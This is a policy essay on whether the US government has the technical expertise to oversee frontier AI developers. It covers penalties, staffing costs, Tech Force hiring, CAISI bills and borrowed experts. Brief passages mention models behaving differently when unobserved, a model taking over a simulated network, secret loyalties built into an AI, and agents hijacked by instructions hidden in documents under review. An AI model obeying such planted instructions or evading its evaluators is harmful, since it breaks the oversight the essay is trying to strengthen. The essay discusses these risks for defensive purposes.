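With s = 10 and d = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter cheating if officials never punish an innocent company (f = 0). If f is 0.05, it has to exceed 200. If f is 0.1, no penalty is large enough, because the company is as likely to be punished when it obeys as when it cheats.

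Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak detection when a breach, such as the secret sale of a banned model, is unmistakable once found. They can't when the rule is to make a model adequately safe and officials wouldn't be able to tell whether it is. They also do nothing about faults the company hasn't noticed, which matter more for AI because developers don't fully understand their own products.

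**Staff can leave or shape the options.** If the state took over a company with its staff, it would employ the experts, but ownership alone may change little. The Energy Department owns Hanford and still could not settle whether the plant's mixers would work. A good precedent for bringing in experts is von Braun's team, which the US Army brought from Germany after the Second World War. By the 1960s many of the same people were checking contractors' work for NASA, but they had spent about 15 years in government service by then.

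AI researchers can also leave more easily than a factory can be moved. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. A nationalised American laboratory could lose researchers too, because many of the leading ones are foreigners who might not get a security clearance. Gladstone AI expects many of the best to accept remote sites and surveillance because they consider the work a calling, but nobody has tested this.

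Those who stay can influence a decision by choosing what to tell the person who makes it. Gladstone AI says dozens of people in government and at the developers told it that company policy teams filter what officials learn, and that some researchers want to speak to the government but aren't allowed to. Its sources are anonymous, and people who contact investigators may be unusually dissatisfied. But the Energy Department had a similar experience with contractors that played down their own safety failures.

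### Who would direct a national project

The dispute is sharpest over proposals to merge the leading American developers into a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted this in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, with the US government "at the helm" and a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. He thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

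That comparison weakens his forecast about who would be in charge. Boeing helped run Future Combat Systems and Lockheed Martin helped run Deepwater, even though the government was formally in charge of both.

Aschenbrenner relies on the smart-buyer premise, though he doesn't use the term. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because some safety measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggest that China is catching up. Someone who can't interpret the measurements would have to accept the researchers' advice or guess. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent, and says whether it would be is perhaps the most important open question. He recalls that the government's uranium committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first, and for months in 1941 ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

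Gladstone AI wants technically informed leaders who can resist superficial fixes, and an oversight team that talks to the researchers directly and constantly. At least one full-time expert on controlling AI would report to the project's leadership and have some authority over what the project builds and uses. This would combine technical knowledge with authority, much as Rickover did at Naval Reactors.

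Other arguments for government control depend less on what officials know. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that state control could improve the odds of survival because fewer groups would be racing to build dangerous systems. Officials wouldn't need to understand the projects for this to help, but someone would still have to judge whether any remaining project was safe.

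An article in Lawfare argues that Apollo is a better model for a national AI programme than the Manhattan Project, which was too narrowly focused. Apollo would be hard to copy, because NASA employed thousands of its own scientists and engineers even though contractors did most of the work.

Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about the opposite danger, that a merged project would give too much power to a few people in government and at the company. They tentatively think centralising would probably do more harm than good. They use part of the smart-buyer argument against a merger, which would remove the rival experts who could detect secret loyalties built into an AI, or other misconduct. They think either arrangement would go well only if the government did its job well. So officials would still need expertise if the companies stayed separate, though they would have more people to ask.

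Some proposals leave development to companies and give governments a veto or the power to set rules. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would hire one or more companies to build the AI, spread the data centres across the member countries, and give every founding member access to switches that shut the data centres down. A founding member could use a switch without understanding the model, but it would need advice it trusted to decide when to do so. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would have companies with international investors develop AGI under rules that governments define. Officials would need to know enough to write those rules, though they would not run the research.

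The Cairo Review expects the US government to tighten its control gradually while the developers stay in private hands. One trigger for going further would be a major advance that officials learned about too late or couldn't evaluate independently. A government that took over a developer for that reason would do so when it understood the technology least. The Cairo Review also reports that Anthropic has placed its own engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations. During Apollo, by contrast, NASA placed its staff in the contractors' plants. The NSA has many experts of its own, so Anthropic's engineers don't necessarily direct its work, but they will know things about the model that the NSA's staff don't.

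Two critics doubt that a government could do this work well. Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues that political pressure would decide matters such as where to build data centres, which more technical staff would not prevent. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, attacks the smart-buyer premise more directly. Supporters of a proposal for publicly built AI had claimed that "more affordable mission-driven staff" would also help the government judge private AI services. Lockwood replies that no such staff exist, because the people who can do this work earn far more than taxpayers would consider affordable.

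He objects to the price of the expertise, and he could be right even if governments need the expertise. AISI has recruited senior people from leading developers, which is partial evidence against him, but its staff test models rather than build them.

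## Whether governments can close the gap

To direct a frontier developer, a government does not need as many AI researchers as the developer has, because it isn't building the model. No testing body could match Anthropic's growth from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. But AISI, with about 90 technical staff, showed that one of Anthropic's models could take over a simulated corporate network.

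### How many experts would be enough

Of a smart buyer's three tasks, evaluating takes the most people, because hacking, biology and a model's behaviour when unobserved each require their own specialists. Specifying takes fewer, since one good standard for judging bypasses would work for every developer.

A government needs only a few people to redirect a developer, but they are the hardest to find. A developer may object that a change would take six months or spoil the model, and only someone who has trained a large model is likely to know whether to believe the objection. That knowledge also goes out of date quickly.

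By a rough calculation, a government that follows five developers would need about 100 people. Running five kinds of test, with 12 people for each, would take 60. Four people for each developer who know its methods well would add 20, and another 20 could write requirements, examine the developers' safety claims and advise the officials who decide. AISI has close to 100 technical staff, so that number is probably about right for testing. It would be too few to run a national AI project the way Naval Reactors ran submarine reactors, with several hundred people at headquarters.

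### What 100 experts would cost

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at $197,200 a year. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) lists this nationwide cap for Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff around Dallas. Some agencies can pay senior scientists up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

Bonuses can add to a salary, but total pay normally can't exceed the top rate on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the most senior officials (Mahmood, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management lists that rate as $253,100 in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). The office can exempt critical posts from the limit.

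Anthropic does not publish its salaries, but its filing for a stock-market listing shows that it spent $1.711 billion on staff in one quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is equivalent to about $1.29 million per employee per year. Roughly $1.1 billion of the quarterly total was stock, and without it the average falls to about $460,000 per year.

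| Rate | Per person per year | 100 people | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary federal scale | $197,200 | $19.7 million | 2.0 |
| Top of the senior scientists' scale | $228,000 | $22.8 million | 2.3 |
| Usual federal limit with bonuses | $253,100 | $25.3 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's average cost without stock | $460,000 | $46 million | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's average cost with stock | $1.29 million | $129 million | 12.9 |

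The comparison is approximate because Anthropic's average covers all employees, not just researchers, and includes benefits and payroll taxes, which the federal figures leave out. If benefits and taxes added a third to the federal cost, 100 senior scientists would cost about $30 million.

On the other hand, Anthropic's figures leave out a large part of what it has promised its staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that in June 2026 the company had not yet counted $23.7 billion of stock awards as a cost. That is about $4.5 million per employee, though the awards also cover some non-employees, and the company won't have divided them equally.

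AISI can't match this either. Its budget of $80 million to $90 million comes to $320,000 to $360,000 for each of the roughly 250 people it had in August 2025. That has to cover computing power and all other expenses as well as pay, so its average salary must be well below Anthropic's, even excluding Anthropic's stock.

CAISI could not afford 100 experts at any of these rates, but the US government easily could. Federal agencies have been committing about $2.9 billion a year to contracts that mention AI. Spending 10 percent of that on keeping expertise in house, the rule Webb and von Braun reportedly agreed on for NASA, would provide $290 million, enough to pay for more than 200 people at Anthropic's full average cost. The obstacles are the pay limits and how little money Congress and the White House have given CAISI.

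Even so, a government would be unwise to try to outbid developers, because they could raise their offers. It has a better chance of hiring people for whom pay isn't decisive, as AISI has shown by recruiting from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's listing might help, because someone who has made millions can afford to take a federal salary.

### Tech Force and War Force

The Trump administration's largest effort to recruit engineers is the US Tech Force, which began in December 2025 and mainly brings early-career technologists into agencies for two years. Fortune (2025) reported that most would earn between $150,000 and $200,000. The Office of Personnel Management wanted 1,000 people in the first cohort.

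About 500 Tech Force engineers had started work by 17 November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The programme had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only 10 of them had started, and only about 60 were at work by June. Kupor, the personnel office's director, says the programme is "going really well", and the increase since June gives that some support.

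Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so a shortage of applicants can't explain the delay. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, nevertheless thinks attracting suitable people is harder than selecting them. Agencies can already skip many of the usual hiring rules for technical AI jobs until 2028.

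Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, puts more of the blame on slow hiring. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, she asks whether an agency could hire an interested candidate within two months, since many take other jobs while they wait. Tech Force's first year fits her view better, though Mahmood may still be right about the much smaller group of people who have trained frontier models.

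Some of the delay came from old rules and procedures. The Energy Department's chief information officer said in June that getting new recruits started takes too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in an August post that the preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily placed him on leave after the post, which could discourage other officials from pointing out what is slowing recruitment.

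The new engineers replace only a small part of what the government has lost. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reported in June that the government had about 16,700 fewer technology workers than when Trump's second term began, after counting new hires. Tech Force's 500 engineers equal 3 percent of that loss. Many of those who left probably ran ordinary computer systems, so the figure is a poor measure of lost AI expertise. But one research group at the tax agency lost 63 people in 2025 who had worked on AI at least part of the time.

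Most Tech Force jobs involve building or modernising the government's own systems. CAISI could benefit too, because its parent, the Department of Commerce, has adopted a procedure for hiring Tech Force fellows (Department of Commerce, 2026). FedScoop's figures do not show whether any fellows went to CAISI.

The two-year terms are a further weakness. A centre of 100 people on such terms would have to replace 50 every year, and a newcomer who spends six months learning the job has used a quarter of the term. Brookings considers fixed-term schemes useful but thinks they need to be combined with investment in longer-term staff.

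*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill from November 2026 that would make it easier for fellows to stay in government. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests that the executive branch could do this without a new law, by exempting former fellows from the usual competition for permanent jobs.

The Pentagon has its own version, called War Force, through which it aims to hire hundreds of software engineers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* reports salaries of $125,776 to $197,200 and two-year terms, which the Pentagon can extend to four years. The Pentagon lost more than 27,000 people in technical occupations, broadly defined, in fiscal year 2025 and the following three months, according to Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026).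 The Pentagon has published no count of War Force hires so far.

War Force engineers will work in military units, installing and adapting software, including frontier AI. Defense Daily reports that a new Pentagon group working on long-range targeting will also draw on Tech Force. These engineers may learn a lot about how models fail in use, which could help the Pentagon write better contracts. But someone whose job is to get a system working quickly isn't well placed to decide whether the military should use it.

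### Two bills on CAISI

The draft Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Paying 100 experts at the top federal rate for senior scientists would leave about $77 million for computing power, secure facilities and other costs. But an authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

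A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, got further. Transformer reports that the House science committee considered it in the last week of June 2026. The bill would give CAISI $20 million, the most a procedural rule allowed, although lawmakers wanted to give more. That is enough to pay 100 people at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, with almost nothing left for tests.

The smaller bill may do more good through its other provisions. It would write CAISI's duties into law, which would make the centre harder to abolish or sideline and might help it recruit. It would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more powers. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the main job of the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is to promote economic growth. The Defense Department has plenty of relevant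 expertise, but if it took over CAISI, it would be both a major customer of the developers and their examiner.

When Transformer described the two bills, before the November elections, neither had become law, and Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced theirs. Democrats and Republicans disagree about how far a federal law should override state AI laws, and the draft's provision on this had put off most Democrats. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and the next Congress would have to start again.

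The ordinary budget process is slow too. Brookings notes that it begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, so an agency that started requesting money for more testers now would normally get it in October 2028. Congress can move faster, as it did after Deepwater and Future Combat Systems, but it usually does so only after something has gone wrong.

### Borrowed experts

Agencies can already borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research and development centers, and share the cost with the home institution. The Pentagon can also bring in staff from companies for limited terms. Mahmood proposes extending the Pentagon's scheme to AI jobs across the government and creating a Tech Force reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year.

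A reserve could supply an expert within days of a dispute like the one over Fable 5. But a reservist could also test a rival's unreleased model and return to their own company the same day. Other developers would have good reason to object, as missile contractors did when they had to show their designs to Ramo-Wooldridge.

The national laboratories, most of which are federally funded research and development centers, are better suited to some of the work. They have secure buildings and staff who understand nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The laboratories could test a model quickly, but a laboratory that depends on a developer for a joint project may be reluctant to embarrass that developer.

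The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess how the government evaluates frontier models. It names four possible centers, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centers have worked on AI and cybersecurity before, hold clearances and take no money from the developers. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

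Using the centers is probably the fastest way to get an independent check on the NSA's secret benchmarks, because they already have contracts and secure facilities. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a center would be criticising an agency within the department that pays for it. A center that has worked on AI before may also lack people who understand how the newest models behave, and the government would have to check this before relying on it.

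Private auditing is easier to expand, since developers can pay for it. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company hires its own auditor. The draft Great American AI Act would improve on this by having CAISI license and oversee auditors. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would still need experts, but their work would shift to telling good auditors from lenient ones.

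The two leading developers have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's listing documents as keeping this promise but making the rest of Amodei's plan depend on the whole industry.

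Embedded evaluators could see failed experiments and arguments among researchers that never reach a finished report. The staff that NASA and Rickover placed in contractors' plants had similar access, but they worked for and reported to the government. An evaluator who reports only to the developer is closer to an internal auditor.

| Borrowed experts | Who judges their work | Who can end the arrangement |
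|---|---|---|
| Company engineers on leave to an agency | The agency | The agency or the engineer |
| FFRDC assessors | The Pentagon and the NSA | The Pentagon |
| Auditors under the accord | The developer that hired them | The developer |
| Auditors under the draft act | CAISI | The developer, which would then need another licensed auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Whoever receives their reports | The developer |

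If a developer can end the arrangement, officials can agree with it in advance that the evaluators' notes will go to the government if the evaluators have to leave. A sudden departure would then at least alert officials that something was wrong. Without such a term, the government might lose its only source of information inside the company just as a dispute begins.

### Using models to check developers

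AI could let a small staff do much more. AISI used AI models for most of the work in its 500 test runs of GPT-6 Astra, which a few researchers could hardly have done by hand.

A hypothetical example shows how much checking people still have to do. Suppose a model grades 500 runs and declares 400 of them clean, but eight of those contain misbehaviour that it missed. If a person rereads 50 of the 400, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the eight is

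1 − (350/400 × 349/399 × … × 343/393) ≈ 0.66.

To raise the chance to 95 percent, the person has to reread about 125 runs, a quarter of the total, so the model saves most of the work. But the calculation assumes that the person recognises misbehaviour when they read it, and an official without technical knowledge might not.

If a government uses one of a developer's models to test another, both may miss the same things because the developer trained them in similar ways. The developer can also change or withdraw the testing model, perhaps during a dispute with the government. AISI mostly used Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the environment for OpenAI's Astra, which reduces the first risk but leaves the institute dependent on another company it has to examine.

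The material under review may also mislead the model that reads it. Mahmood notes that attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in documents or web pages. A model that checks a developer's records could encounter such instructions too, whether a person planted them or the tested model wrote them.

Officials can limit these problems by comparing results from several companies' models, and by keeping a model with published weights on government computers, where no supplier can alter it. Such a model may be less capable, but it could still find many obvious faults. From time to time, the government could also check how many known errors it catches in old test results.

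### Hiring from the companies under test

An expert who comes from a developer may be lenient with it. Fortune reports that managers who join Tech Force from private companies become government employees and must follow ethics rules, but don't have to sell their stock. If someone holds $10 million of a developer's stock, a 1 percent rise in its value gains them $100,000, which is about half a year's pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale. They could easily lose more than that by deciding to block a release.

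A Tech Force engineer who hopes to work for a frontier developer in two years also has a reason to avoid conflict with that company. The companies that support Tech Force have promised to consider its members for jobs afterwards, and OPM's launch statement lists xAI, a frontier developer, as one of those companies.

Requiring people to sell their stock would help, but it would also deter recruits. Mahmood lists the existing rules on selling stock among the reasons experts stay away. Anthropic's employees may also be unable to sell quickly. IBTimes UK reports that eligible holders could transfer only 10 percent of their stock subject to transfer restrictions when trading begins, and another 35 percent after the company publishes its annual results.

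Agencies can keep recruits away from decisions about companies they have a stake in, but then a former Anthropic engineer couldn't judge the models they know best. A reasonable compromise is to let that engineer explain how the company works and suggest questions, while colleagues from elsewhere run the tests and draw the conclusions.

AISI's record suggests that a testing body can hire from industry and still criticize it. AISI published unflattering results on Astra even though it had recruited senior staff from developers. People may also leave a developer because they disapprove of it, which can bias them against it. Hiring staff with varied backgrounds and publishing findings that outsiders can check would help against both kinds of bias.

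### Expertise that nobody has to use

More experts would change little if officials could still ignore them, as the Coast Guard's managers ignored their engineers' warnings about the Deepwater patrol boats. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could use the smaller bill's money to do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

This is a strong reason to give CAISI more authority, but a weaker reason not to hire experts. A government can create authority quickly in a crisis, as Lutnick's letter showed, whereas even Tech Force needed most of a year to put 500 ordinary engineers to work. If officials gain authority before the experts are in place, they will have to use it without them. In the EU, some of the authority depends on what the experts find.

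Expertise and authority have to grow together. One modest step would be to require a written assessment from CAISI before the Commerce Department restricts a model, or within two weeks after the restriction in an emergency. Officials could still overrule the assessment, but they would have to know its findings, and Congress could later ask why they overruled it.

Experts also need access to information about how a model was developed. A tester who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the developer tried a safer version and abandoned it. CAISI and AISI get this kind of information only when a company chooses to share it, so more staff won't help unless the law or a contract gives the agencies a right to it.

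### A more capable state

A government that understands AI better may also be better able to misuse it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about domestic surveillance, and an administration with its own engineers would depend less on a company that refused to help. Officials with more control over developers could use that control to punish companies they dislike. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI, apparently in part because he had worked for a company it disliked.

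Keeping officials ignorant would not prevent much of this. Lutnick's letter took two models off the market without any published evaluation. An independent technical body can make such an order harder to abuse, because a court or congressional committee can compare the official reason with the body's test results. Without one, a company that suspects a political motive can cite only its own experts, whom officials can dismiss as biased.

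That defence fails if the government controls what the testers may say, as it has since June 2026, when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. It also does nothing about misuse by agencies that build their own AI systems. Finding out that a model is dangerous takes some of the same skills as using it for surveillance, but the jobs are different, and a government can choose which to fill. So far the US has put about 500 engineers into jobs that mostly involve building and running AI and other software, and it is recruiting hundreds more for the military. Meanwhile, the centre that tests frontier models has been losing staff.
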